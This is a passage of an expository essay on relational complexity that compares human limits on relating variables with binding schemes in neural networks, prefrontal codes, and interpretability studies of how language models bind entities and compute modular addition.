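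In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), 30 academics were given bar graphs alongside unfinished verbal descriptions of interactions, and had to complete each description to match its graph. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. One comment about the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Performance on a five-way interaction was no better than chance, and confidence fell too.

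Halford, Baker and colleagues concluded that a structure defined on four variables is at the limit of human capacity. This agrees with the 1998 figure only in name. To reach four, they counted the factors in a four-way interaction, such as flavour, icing, freezing and fat, and left out the preference that these factors explain. In 1998 Halford and colleagues had included the outcome, which would make the same interaction a relation among five variables. The results look different when both studies use both counts:

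| Finding | Factors only | Including the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Poll: most common answer | 3 | 4 |
| Bar graphs: accuracy and speed fall | 4 | 5 |
| Bar graphs: performance at chance | 5 | 6 |

The two studies largely agree. Most of the academics polled were not confident beyond three-way interactions, and performance in the experiment declined at four-way interactions. With the outcome included, people seem to cope with four variables, struggle with five and fail at six. Including the outcome is the better way to count because it matches the definition of arity for addition and every other relation in which one quantity depends on others. *Relational knowledge*, a later review by Halford, Wilson and Phillips (2010), put the limit at one quaternary relation at a time. That fits the point where performance starts to fall, but a firm ceiling would be nearer five variables.

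Both figures come from a small group of academics, who may be better than other people at reading graphs or persisting with hard ones. The results may therefore not support the claim in the university's announcement that most humans cannot relate more than four variables. The experiment measured how many variables people can relate in one step, so it does not show that people could not understand a five-dimensional world, as Halford claims in the announcement. A point in five-dimensional space has five coordinates, but people can consider these one at a time or treat the point as a single item, much as they do with velocity.

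### Transitive inference and sentences

The bar graphs show where performance breaks down, while another kind of experiment measures effort on problems that people can solve. Murray Maybery, Bain and Halford published one in 1986 that compared relating two things with relating three. As Halford and colleagues describe it, adults read a premise such as "Tom is smarter than John" and signalled when they had taken it in. They then read a second premise, such as "John is smarter than Stan", and signalled when they had combined the two. Finally, they saw a target statement and pressed a button to indicate whether it was consistent with the premises. At some point during each problem a tone sounded, and the participant had to say "beep" as fast as possible. A slow "beep" suggests that the main task is taking up most of the person's capacity.

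In the control task the premises had nobody in common, as in "Tom is smarter than John, Peter is smarter than Stan". People had to remember both but could not combine them. If relating three things takes more capacity than relating two, responses to the tone should be slowest during the second premise, and only when the premises share a person. Maybery and colleagues found this pattern. They also found that combining premises imposed a higher load than understanding negative statements such as "John is not as tall as Tom", which earlier researchers had considered the demanding part.

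The count of three includes the outcome if it refers to the two premises and the conclusion, as in the reduction test. But Halford and colleagues also describe the combined premises as an ordered list of three people, which has no separate outcome. Elsewhere in the same article, they use a size ordering of three things as an example of a relation that people can break down into binary ones. The ordering of Tom, John and Stan breaks down in the same way, so the claim that the task is ternary has to rest on the work of combining the premises. Halford and colleagues defend it on that ground in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*. John could be first or second given only "John is smarter than Stan", and second or third given only "Tom is smarter than John", so people need both premises to place him second.

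Maybery's study supports the idea that load rises when people relate three variables instead of two, but it cannot show the maximum number they can relate. A study by Posner and Boies (1971), which used the tone method, is consistent with a rise in load from one variable to two. People found comparing a second letter with a first more demanding than recognising the first letter by itself.

Andrews and Halford (1994) tested higher levels of relational complexity by asking people to rate how easy various sentences were to understand. The hardest kind was "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed." The actor liked the teacher, the teacher watched the clown, and the clown laughed. The reader can assign nearly none of the roles until the verbs arrive, and then has to assign five more or less together: who liked, who was liked, who watched, who was watched, and who laughed.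 The same events are easy to understand in the order "The actor liked the teacher who watched the clown who laughed", because the reader can assign each verb's roles before reaching the next verb.

Difficulty ratings rose with the number of roles, and rose more steeply for sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Participants could also mark a sentence as incomprehensible, and did so only for sentences with four or five roles. Sentences with five roles received 88% of these judgements, and 96% of those five-role judgements were for nested sentences. Andrews, Birney and Halford's *Relational processing and working memory capacity in comprehension of relative clause sentences* also suggests that complex relations between nouns and verbs may explain why some relative clauses are hard.

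These figures seem to agree with a limit of four, but they rest on yet another way of counting. Andrews and Halford counted bindings, each pairing a particular noun with a role it fills, and did not include an outcome. The sentence has three people but five roles, because the clown and the teacher each fill two. People may well find five bindings too many, but this does not show that they cannot relate five separate variables.

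### Item limits and interference

Nelson Cowan, another psychologist of working memory, proposes a limit on how many items people can hold in mind, rather than how many they can relate. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, he describes a central memory store that holds three to five meaningful items in young adults. If that is right, people may fail on complex interactions, such as those among five variables, simply because they cannot keep all the variables in mind.

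An item limit would not explain Maybery's results so easily, because the transitive inference imposed a greater load than the control task even though it named three people and the control task named four. Some evidence from brain damage also weighs against an item limit. Waltz, Knowlton and Holyoak, who commented on the 1998 article, reported that patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex had a selective difficulty with complex relations, while patients with damage to the anterior temporal lobes did not.

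Relating things therefore seems to add difficulty beyond that of storing them. But a limit on how many items people can store could still be why performance collapses on five-way interactions. Both explanations predict that someone trying to understand an unfamiliar concept will have trouble at around four or five variables that they have not learned to chunk. Notes or a diagram that keeps the variables in view should remove much of the difficulty if the problem is storage, but less of it if the problem is relating them. The bar graphs stayed in view in the 2005 experiment, which is some evidence against storage being the whole explanation, though participants still had to remember their intermediate comparisons.

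David Navon raised a different objection to experiments in which people do two tasks at once. One task may interfere with the other, for example because the responses conflict, even if the tasks don't draw on a shared capacity. This could have happened when people said "beep" while reading about Tom and John. Maybery and colleagues checked for conflicting responses and similar effects, and concluded that these could not explain their results. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford and colleagues also describe a method that avoids the problem. People do an easy version of the main task together with a second task, and researchers use their performance on the second task to predict how well they will do on a hard version of the main task alone. Because the second task is absent during the hard version, interference between tasks cannot explain any correlation between the two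 scores. Navon's objection also does not apply to the experiments with bar graphs or sentence ratings, where people had only one task.

People might also confuse similar items within a single task. The clown, the teacher and the actor, for example, could all plausibly watch or like each other. Andrews and Halford tested this by including sentences in which only one noun made sense in each role, such as "The boy patted the puppy". These cues somewhat reduced the effect of the number of roles on difficulty ratings, but made no difference to which sentences people called incomprehensible. Confusion between similar nouns is therefore unlikely to fully explain why sentences with more roles are harder to understand.

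### Dependence on strategy

Critics also questioned whether a task has a relational complexity at all, since people may do it in different ways. Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle argued that transitive inference does not require combining premises. In some experiments, animals or children learn over many trials to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. When they first see B and D together, they tend to choose B. Even pigeons do this, and a model that learns only how strongly to prefer each item can reproduce their choices without representing any relation.

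Halford and colleagues accept the findings but reply that complexity is a property of the process a person uses, and that the pigeons' process differs from combining two premises after hearing each once. The conditions of a task can also change the process. Children who are allowed to arrange blocks as they receive each premise can put A next to B, then add C, so they need to consider only one relation per decision. They do much better than children who have to combine the premises mentally.

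Pascual-Leone thought this made the theory too flexible, and called chunking and segmentation "theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies". If people succeed on a task that should be beyond them, the theory's defenders can always say that people chunked or segmented it. The variables in even a simple proportion such as 4/8 = 12/24 can be counted in more than one way. Pascual-Leone counts the four numbers and the two ratios, for a total of six. Halford and colleagues count four, but agree that someone who works out 4/8 = 0.5 and 12/24 = 0.5 and compares the results needs to relate only three variables at a time. They maintain that understanding why this method works requires relating all four.

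They answer the charge of flexibility by saying that researchers should establish how people do a task before counting its variables, and that people cannot process sources of information one after another when the meaning of each depends on the others. They also say that they predicted effects of complexity in several tasks, including balance-scale problems, before anyone had observed them. This answer is good where independent evidence of the strategy exists, as it does for transitive inference. It is much weaker for a new task, because a researcher who knows only that people solved a problem with six variables cannot tell whether they related all six at once or divided the problem.

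Halford and colleagues cite work with children as further evidence that the counts measure something real. In some studies, children first mastered every part of a procedure through training, and complexity still had a large effect, especially on the younger ones. Andrews (1996) gave children aged four to eight six kinds of task, including transitivity, classification and sentence comprehension, and varied the relational complexity within each. Performance on all six reflected a single underlying factor, which correlated at 0.79 with fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), 0.66 with working memory and 0.80 with age. Because of the correlation with age, the tasks may agree partly because older children do better at most things.

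## How a vector can hold a relation, and what more variables cost

Halford and colleagues call a relation's arity its "dimensionality" and warn readers not to confuse it with the number of elements in a vector. The two are still not always clearly separated. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tests language models on problems of graded relational complexity. It defines that complexity in much the same way, as the number of independent sources of variation, but adds that the necessary representations "span as many dimensions as there are such sources".

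The sentence is true by definition if "dimensions" means argument places, but measurements contradict it if "dimensions" means dimensions of activation space. The day of the week spans two dimensions in Mistral 7B, and the character count spans about six in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though each is a single variable.

The number of coordinates is still connected to the number of variables being related, because the network has to encode which item fills which place. In some codes, each extra variable multiplies the number of coordinates.

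### Tensor products

To encode "John loves Mary", a network has to bind each person to a role, lover or loved. The simplest encoding, which just adds the vectors for John, Mary and loving, gives the same sum for "Mary loves John".

Halford and colleagues use a tensor product for binding. Suppose John is the vector (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1). The network multiplies every coordinate of the lover's vector by every coordinate of the loved person's vector and arranges the four products in a grid, with one row for each of the lover's coordinates. For "John loves Mary", the rows are (0, 1) and (0, 0). For "Mary loves John", they are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the grids differ.

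The network finds whom John loves by multiplying each row of the first grid by the matching coordinate of John's vector and adding the results. This gives 1 × (0, 1) + 0 × (0, 0) = (0, 1), which is Mary's vector. Doing the same with the columns and Mary's vector gives John's. The network can therefore use the code to answer questions in either direction, as a person who understands a relation can.

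The full model also has a vector for the relation itself, so the grid for "loves" becomes a cube. The model stores further facts by adding them to the same cube, which requires no extra units (a unit is a part of the network that holds one number). In simulations, Halford and colleagues stored addition and multiplication together without interference. Given 2 and 3, the network returns 5 with the vector for addition and 6 with the vector for multiplication. Retrieval is exact only if the vectors for different items are at right angles to one another and have length 1. Otherwise, similar items interfere.

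A relation with *k* arguments requires *k* + 1 vectors, one for the relation and one for each argument. If each vector has *n* coordinates, their tensor product has *n*^(*k*+1) coordinates. The table gives this number for *n* = 16, and the largest *n* for which the whole product fits into 7,168 units, the width of Kimi K3.

| Arity | Units needed when *n* = 16 | Largest *n* that fits in 7,168 units |
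|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 84 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 19 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 5 |

With 16 coordinates per vector, a binary relation would exactly fill the width of a layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and a ternary relation would need about nine times the width of Kimi K3. A quaternary relation would fit into Kimi K3's width only if each vector had at most five coordinates, which allows at most five items at right angles to one another in each place.

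Adding variables requires more units rather than more time. If every unit works in parallel, retrieving the missing part of a quaternary relation takes at most seven steps. Halford and colleagues suggest that people may be able to relate only about four variables because all those units have to be active, and activity uses up resources. The formula gives a reason to expect some limit, but not four in particular, because each new variable multiplies the number of units by the same factor *n*.

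Their simulations also weaken the link between arity and number of units. They disabled up to 93.75% of the units in a tensor for quaternary relations with *n* = 16, which left as few as 65,536, the number in an intact tensor for ternary relations. The remaining units could still reliably distinguish stored facts from others. Robustness depended on the ratio of facts to units. The full million units provide room for every possible combination of items, but a network that stores only a few facts needs far fewer.

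Another family of models separates the arguments by time. Units for the role of lover fire in step with units for John, and at a different moment in each cycle, units for the role of loved person fire in step with units for Mary. Halford and colleagues cite estimates that a cycle can contain about four to six distinct moments. Five would be enough for a relation symbol and four arguments, which matches the human limit more directly than the tensor formula does. But the estimates come from assumptions about the timing of neurons, and an ordinary language model has no such cycle.

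### Binding each item to its role

Paul Smolensky proposed a cheaper scheme in 1990. As Halford and colleagues describe it, the network forms a separate product for each role and adds the results:

lover ⊗ John + loved ⊗ Mary,

where ⊗ stands for the tensor product. With *k* roles and vectors of *n* coordinates for the items, this takes *nk* units. When *n* is 16, relations of arity one to four need 16, 32, 48 and 64 units, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of roles.

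The saving comes at a price when the network stores several facts. Adding "Tom loves Wendy" to the same units gives

lover ⊗ John + loved ⊗ Mary + lover ⊗ Tom + loved ⊗ Wendy.

Storing "John loves Wendy" and "Tom loves Mary" produces the same sum as storing "John loves Mary" and "Tom loves Wendy". The sum records who loves and who is loved, but not who loves whom, much as splitting the table of games and places produced false rows in the reduction test. The problem is worse for arithmetic. Once the network has stored enough addition facts, nearly every number fills every role, and it can no longer recover what 2 and 3 add up to.

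One remedy is to give each fact its own block of units, which uses *nk* units per fact. Halford and colleagues point out that if every possible combination is a fact, this requires *k* times as many units as their tensor product.

That worst case is unusual. A ternary relation with *n* = 16 has 4,096 possible facts, and the tensor product needs fewer units than the role-filler scheme only when more than a third of them are true. In a relation such as addition, where two variables determine the third, at most 256 are true. Separate blocks for all of them take 12,288 units, compared with 65,536 for the tensor product. Neither figure includes the units that carry out the retrieval. The role-filler scheme can therefore need fewer units even for relations that people find hard.

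### A vector of fixed length

A third scheme, by Tony Plate, keeps the length fixed however many roles there are. It replaces the tensor product with circular convolution, which combines two vectors *a* and *b* of length *n* into a third vector *c* of the same length:

*c*ⱼ = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ₋ᵢ,

where the index *j* − *i* wraps around to the end of the vector when it falls below the first position. This amounts to computing the grid of *n*² products and adding them up along its diagonals. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have nine products, which convolution adds up to give (5, 6, 1).

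The network convolves each role with its filler and adds the results, so a vector of the same length *n* can hold either a unary or a quaternary relation. According to Halford and colleagues, Plate superimposed 840 different role-filler pairs on 512 units.

Because convolution compresses *n*² products into *n* numbers, retrieval gives only a noisy version of the answer. The network must then compare this version with a store of known vectors and pick the closest, a step called clean-up. Halford and colleagues argue that the clean-up memory must keep every fact on separate units to avoid ambiguity, and that in the worst case this takes more units than their tensor product. They also doubt that the scheme can chunk a relation as people do, because its vectors are already compressed and a chunk would not resemble its parts.

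The objection is fair about the total hardware but less convincing about vector length. To recognise a noisy version of Mary, a network needs a store of people, which is much smaller than a store of every fact about them. It needs to store whole facts only if it must find which of many facts fits a cue. It could also keep the clean-up memory in its permanent weights, whereas the theory of relational complexity concerns what has to be active at the same time. Wherever the memory is, it does not lengthen the vector that carries the relation, which is the vector researchers measure when they count the dimensions of an activation.

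### Exclusive-or and product coordinates

Binding schemes show how many coordinates a network may use to store a relation. A different calculation gives the number it needs for an answer to be read from its activations in the simplest way, with a linear readout. This readout projects the activation onto a direction, as the latitude probe does, and outputs "yes" if the result is above a threshold.

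Suppose an animal receives a reward after a blue square or a green diamond, but not after a blue diamond or a green square. This rule is an exclusive-or, because the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two properties has changed. Let *x* be 1 for blue and −1 for green, and let *y* be 1 for a square and −1 for a diamond. A linear readout with weights *u* and *v* and threshold *t* would have to satisfy

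*u* + *v* > *t* and −*u* − *v* > *t* for the rewarded pairs,

*u* − *v* ≤ *t* and −*u* + *v* ≤ *t* for the others.

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives 0 > 2*t*, and adding those in the second gives 0 ≤ 2*t*, so no weights can satisfy both lines.

The problem disappears if the activation has a third coordinate equal to the product *xy*, which is 1 for the rewarded pairs and −1 for the others. The four objects now span three dimensions instead of two, and the readout needs only the new coordinate.

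The rule is also irreducible in the psychologists' sense. A table of colour, shape and outcome has four rows, but any two of its columns contain all four possible combinations. Rejoining the two-column tables therefore produces eight rows, four of them false. The effective complexity is three, counting the outcome. The interaction order is two. This is the largest number of inputs whose joint effect on an output is not the sum of the effects of smaller groups.

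More variables allow more products. Four binary variables give four single-variable terms, six products of two, four products of three and one product of all four, for a total of 15. In general, *k* binary variables give 2^*k* − 1 terms. Twelve variables give 4,095, one fewer than the width of Llama-3.1-8B. An activation with a coordinate for every term would let a linear readout compute any yes-or-no function of the variables.

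A tensor product generates these same products. The tensor product of (1, *x*) and (1, *y*) has the entries 1, *x*, *y* and *xy*, and each further variable doubles the number of entries. But a network that computes one particular function needs only the products that function uses, so 2^*k* − 1 is a maximum and can be far more than a given task requires.

### Mixed codes in the brain

Neuroscientists have used this reasoning to explain why many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, respond to confusing combinations of things. Miller and Fusi (2013) consider an animal that must respond when the second of two pictures is the correct partner of the first. This task is an exclusive-or, so no linear readout can solve it if each neuron responds only to the first picture or only to the second. It becomes solvable with one more neuron, which distinguishes between the two possible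 partners only after a particular first picture.

Such a neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning its response is not a sum of separate responses to each variable. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that these neurons give the brain high-dimensional codes, from which a simple readout can produce a huge number of different responses.

In their article, Miller and Fusi announced an experiment on the value of such codes. Two monkeys saw two objects in succession and later had to recognise the sequence or reproduce it with eye movements. Three variables (the first object, the second object and the type of test) defined 24 situations. The researchers recorded from 237 prefrontal neurons and resampled them to estimate the dimension for larger populations. The estimate reached 24, the maximum the measure allowed, whereas neurons that each responded to one variable would have produced fewer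 than eight dimensions. So 24 dimensions would have been available to represent a relation among three variables.

When the monkeys reproduced the sequence incorrectly, the dimension fell sharply, even though a linear readout could identify both objects as well as when they were correct. Mixed coding therefore seems to matter for using the information as well as for storing it. This is only a correlation, however, and it does not show which of the many possible combinations the monkeys' brains were using.

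Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, count a variable as in an abstract format if a readout trained in some situations also works in situations left out of training. The variable then has roughly the same direction across situations. If the readout works only in situations like those it was trained on, the code may give each situation its own unrelated pattern.

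They tried the test on an artificial network that was given images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and had to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear readout of the last hidden layer could learn all 35 with nearly 100% accuracy, but only the two that the network had learned to report passed the test of abstraction.

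One of the other 33 puts 1, 3, 6 and 8 in one group and 2, 4, 5 and 7 in the other. This is the exclusive-or of the two trained properties, since the first group contains the small odd digits and the large even ones. A researcher could therefore read a relation of effective complexity three from a network whose training never required it. Having many dimensions permits this readout, but does not show that the network represents the relation as a separate variable.

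The same gap appeared in monkeys that had to learn, without any signal, which of two sets of rules applied. After an image appeared, a readout from one prefrontal area identified the current set about 90% of the time but performed at chance in situations it had not been trained on. Bernardi and colleagues also report that abstraction, measured just before an image appeared, was significantly lower when monkeys went on to make errors, while ordinary readout accuracy was not. This contrast is uncertain because the average drops in the two prefrontal areas were nearly the same size for both measures, at 0.05 to 0.07, and the estimates for ordinary accuracy were much noisier.

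Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) studied how neurons represent a relation as animals learn it, in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*. They trained two macaques on the rule about blue squares and green diamonds, and recorded 376 neurons from the animals' first exposure to the task to the end of training. They divided training into four stages. In the first stage, a linear readout could already recover colour, shape and the exclusive-or. By the last stage, colour and shape had become harder to read, while accuracy for the exclusive-or had not changed significantly.

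Dimension fell over the same period, as measured by how well a readout could learn all 35 ways of splitting eight kinds of object into two equal groups. The share of variance along the first principal axis rose from 47% to 58%. Each session sampled new neurons, so Wójcik and colleagues could not follow individual cells, but the direction of change fits their model of an efficient code. In that model, every neuron responds only to the exclusive-or, and the outcome of a ternary relation lies along a single direction. The relation the monkeys had to learn stayed the same throughout, and they got better at anticipating the reward as dimension fell.

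### How language models bind items in a text

Language models face the binding problem whenever a text mentions more than one thing. A model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to track which colour belongs to which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a common solution in every sufficiently large model they examined from the Pythia and LLaMA families. The model attaches one marker vector to "green" and "square" and a different one to "blue" and "circle", and finds the colour of the square by matching markers. These vectors lie in a continuous subspace, and the model distinguishes two of them more easily the farther apart they are.

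The markers resemble the labels that Halford and colleagues considered for keeping facts separate in role-filler schemes. They thought it implausible that people label every sum they know. But a language model needs labels only for the items in the current text, and these labels can share a subspace, so a new pair does not require a longer activation.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reported that a subspace of the activations mainly encodes the order in which items appear, such as whether a box comes first or second, and that changing the activation inside this subspace changes which attribute the model assigns to each item. On this account, a model finds what is in a box by working out the box's place in the list and looking up the content with the same place.

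This mechanism works well for short lists, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that it becomes unreliable in longer ones. They separated it from two other mechanisms by copying activations between texts. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves its answer, into the model's processing of the first.

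If the activation carries a position, the model should answer "jam", because Ann is second in the second text and jam is second in the first. If it carries the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the first text. If it carries a pointer directly to the answer, the model should answer "pie". With lists of 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and many of the others came from the name or the pointer.

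The pointer is necessary because these models pass information only forwards through a text. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, so a model cannot work out who loves tea by searching for a name already marked with "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and a formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

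Some of their texts had groups of three items, but the effective complexity was still two because no item appeared in more than one group. Each item therefore identified its group, so by the reduction test one can split a table of the triples into two tables of pairs and rejoin them without error. A test of ternary binding would need items that recur in different combinations, as in the example of John and Mark's games.

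*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measures how many pairs a model can keep apart. Each trial lists names, each with a task, then adds distracting text and asks for the task of one name chosen at random. Of 30 open models, three reached the test's maximum of 24 pairs, so their true capacities may be higher. The capacities depend on an accuracy cut-off, and the table of 30 models omits the full curves that would show whether the cut-off distorts them. The paper provides such curves for twelve models of up to about 3 billion parameters.

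A capacity of 24 pairs measures storage. The list is a binary relation however long it is, as is a remembered string of digits. Width does not guarantee even this storage. Pythia-70M, the smallest model in the test, has a width of 512, which is also the length of the vectors in which Plate superimposed 840 bindings. With only one pair to remember, it gave the right task 7% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing.

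## Concepts for which the two counts differ

A relation among a few variables can take many coordinates to encode, while a single coordinate can carry the result of a relation among any number of variables. Four concepts illustrate how dimension and arity differ: the category "dog", the parity of four bits, a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and addition modulo 113.

### The category "dog"

"Fido is a dog" is a statement about one thing. Halford and colleagues count class membership as a unary relation, along with states such as "John is happy" and actions such as "Tom ran". "Dog" therefore has an arity of one when applied to a thing.

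Although the sentence mentions both Fido and a category, only the animal varies, because the category is always "dog". The general relation "is a kind of" has two variables, since it also holds between other pairs, such as sparrows and birds. Halford and colleagues give the example of a table of mothers and children in which the mother is always Jenny. A list of Jenny's children contains the same information, so one variable is enough.

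The code for a category takes up more dimensions. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan and Eastern Asia, or dolphins, cetaceans and mammals. For each level, they estimated a linear map from a member's activation to its category's activation, then inverted the map to obtain one direction per category. To classify a new item, they projected its activation onto every direction and picked the category with the largest projection.

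In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave the right category for 72% of organisms, counting only those that the model could classify in a multiple-choice question. It correctly placed the dolphin among the Cetacea, but one level up it placed it among fish. Sakata and colleagues also subtracted the direction for the true category from the activations and added the direction for another. In 57% of cases, the model then gave the added category a higher probability than the true one. So the directions influence the model's answers, though not reliably.

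By one estimate, a whole hierarchy occupies about 150 to 250 dimensions in models with widths of roughly 3,000 to 5,000. Each category has a single direction within that space, so the dimension of its code equals its arity, but only by coincidence. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) describes a model for images and text with separate vectors for black dogs, brown dogs, bulldogs and hot dogs, all under the token "Dog". A choice among several categories takes more dimensions still. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises earlier research in which such a choice corresponds to a solid shape with one category's vector at each corner. Four breeds of dog might form a tetrahedron, which spans three dimensions, although breed is one variable with four possible values.

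### The parity of four bits

The parity of four bits is odd if an odd number of them are 1. A staircase light with four switches works the same way. Flipping any switch turns the light on or off, so whether it is on depends on the positions of all four.

A very small network can compute parity. Let *s* be the sum of the four bits. A layer of four units computes

ReLU(*s*), ReLU(*s* − 1), ReLU(*s* − 2) and ReLU(*s* − 3),

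and the output adds them with weights 1, −2, 2 and −2. If three bits are 1, the units hold 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, which means odd. If all four bits are 1, the output is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0, which means even. The layer has a width of four, and the answer takes up one coordinate.

For the reduction test, parity is a table with five columns, one for each of the four bits and one for the answer. Of the 32 possible rows, 16 are true, because each setting of the bits has one correct answer. Deleting the fourth bit's column leaves all 16 combinations of values in the other four columns, because whatever the other three bits and the answer are, some value of the fourth bit makes the row true. Deleting any other column has the same result.

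The four-column tables for four-bit parity contain every combination of values, so they rule out no rows. For example, the row "1, 0, 0, 0, even" is false, but without its fourth bit it matches the true row "1, 0, 0, 1, even". Removing any other single entry also leaves a match with a true row. Rejoining all the four-column tables therefore produces all 32 possible rows, half of them false. Tables with fewer columns also contain every combination, so they exclude no rows either. The effective complexity is five, the same as the arity. This generalises the result for exclusive-or, which is the parity of two bits.

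The count of five includes the answer as a variable. By the same convention, "dog" would have an arity of two, counting the thing and the answer "yes" or "no". Including the answer matters little here, because parity still depends on four inputs and "dog" on one.

### A weighted sum of 1,000 inputs

A weighted sum, the calculation that the latitude probe performs on a city's activation, has a fixed weight for each input:

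*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀.

Most units in a neural network begin with a calculation of this kind. For example, the inputs may be the 1,000 coordinates of a layer, and the result takes up one coordinate.

Suppose no weight is zero and each input can be any number. The table for this relation has 1,001 columns and infinitely many rows. Deleting any column leaves 1,000 columns that can hold any combination of values, because some value in the missing column always makes the equation true. The smaller tables therefore do not restrict the values, so the relation, like parity, fails the reduction test, and its effective complexity is 1,001.

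By this count the sum is hundreds of times as complex as parity, but its interaction order is lower. If *x*₁ rises by 1, *y* changes by *w*₁, whatever the other 999 inputs are. The joint effect of the inputs is the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction order is one. In parity, flipping the first bit changes the answer from even to odd or from odd to even, depending on the other three. If each bit is 1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, parity is the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄. No sum of functions that each use fewer than four bits equals this product, so the interaction order is four.

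As the weighted sum shows, a high arity does not imply a high interaction order. A high interaction order also does not imply that the relation is irreducible. Suppose three people vote yes (1) or no (−1) and the majority wins. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the votes, the outcome is

(*x* + *y* + *z* − *xyz*)/2.

This rule has an interaction order of three because of the product of all three votes. Its table has four columns, but it splits without loss into three tables of three columns, each containing two of the votes and the outcome. Among three people, at least two always agree, and the outcome is their vote. Rejoining the tables therefore gives only rows from the original table, so the effective complexity is three, although the arity is four.

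The majority rule also shows how easily a network can raise the interaction order, because the rule is only a sum followed by a threshold at zero. Networks usually apply a nonlinear step such as ReLU after each weighted sum, so a layer of simple sums can begin a calculation in which every input interacts with many others.

### Computing the sum and the parity in steps

A person can compute the weighted sum of the 1,000 inputs by hand, multiplying each input by its weight and keeping a running total of the products. Each multiplication relates three variables (the weight, the input and their product), and so does each addition (the previous total, the new product and the new total). The whole calculation takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions.

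A person can find the parity of four bits in three steps, by finding the parity of the first two bits, combining it with the third bit, then combining that result with the fourth. Each step relates three values, which are the parity so far, the next bit and the new parity. Both tasks therefore have a relational complexity of at most three, although one relation has an arity of 1,001 and the other an arity of five.

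These strategies work because a small summary can replace all the inputs so far. For parity, the summary is either "odd" or "even", and the same rule applies at every step. Four bits have 16 settings, so there are 65,536 possible yes-or-no rules. For about two-thirds of them, though, a person who has read the first two bits must remember both, because each of the four combinations leads to a different pattern of later answers. The person could name each combination and carry the name forward, so that each step still related three variables, but they would first have to learn an arbitrary table for every step.

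Computing a result in steps also does not give a full understanding of the relation. The running total is a chunk, so someone who reaches 412 cannot tell from the total whether it came from one large term or many small ones. They can go back and examine one input at a time, which is easy here because each input has its own fixed effect. It is harder to see what kinds of input produce a high total, because that may depend on a pattern across hundreds of weights, and each step uses only one.

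Similarly, a person who computes parity in steps may not notice that flipping any two bits leaves the answer unchanged. They can work this out without considering all four bits together, because the first flip reverses the running parity and the second reverses it back. This argument is short because parity is so regular. An arbitrary rule may have no such argument, and a person who can compute every answer may have no better description of the rule than the list of answers. A person can also follow a teacher's steps without being able to plan them, and planning was the hard part of the puzzle about days of the week.

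### Addition modulo 113

The parity and weighted-sum examples are artificial. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that had learned its own code for a relation. They trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37.

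The network had one layer, a width of 128, and 512 hidden units. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised these pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places numbers on circles. Each circle has a frequency *k*, the number of times one goes round it while counting from 0 to 113. The network mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves it by 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45 degrees. If *ω* = 2π*k*/113, the calculation for each frequency has three steps:

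1. The network converts *a* into cos(*ωa*) and sin(*ωa*), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for *b*.

2. It multiplies these coordinates and combines the products to add the two angles:

   cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*ωa*)cos(*ωb*) − sin(*ωa*)sin(*ωb*),

   sin(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*ωa*)cos(*ωb*) + cos(*ωa*)sin(*ωb*).

   A full turn returns to the same point, so this step subtracts 113 automatically where necessary.

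3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

The network then adds each answer's scores over all five frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total. With only one frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and some wrong answers would score 0.998. With five equally weighted frequencies, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at others.

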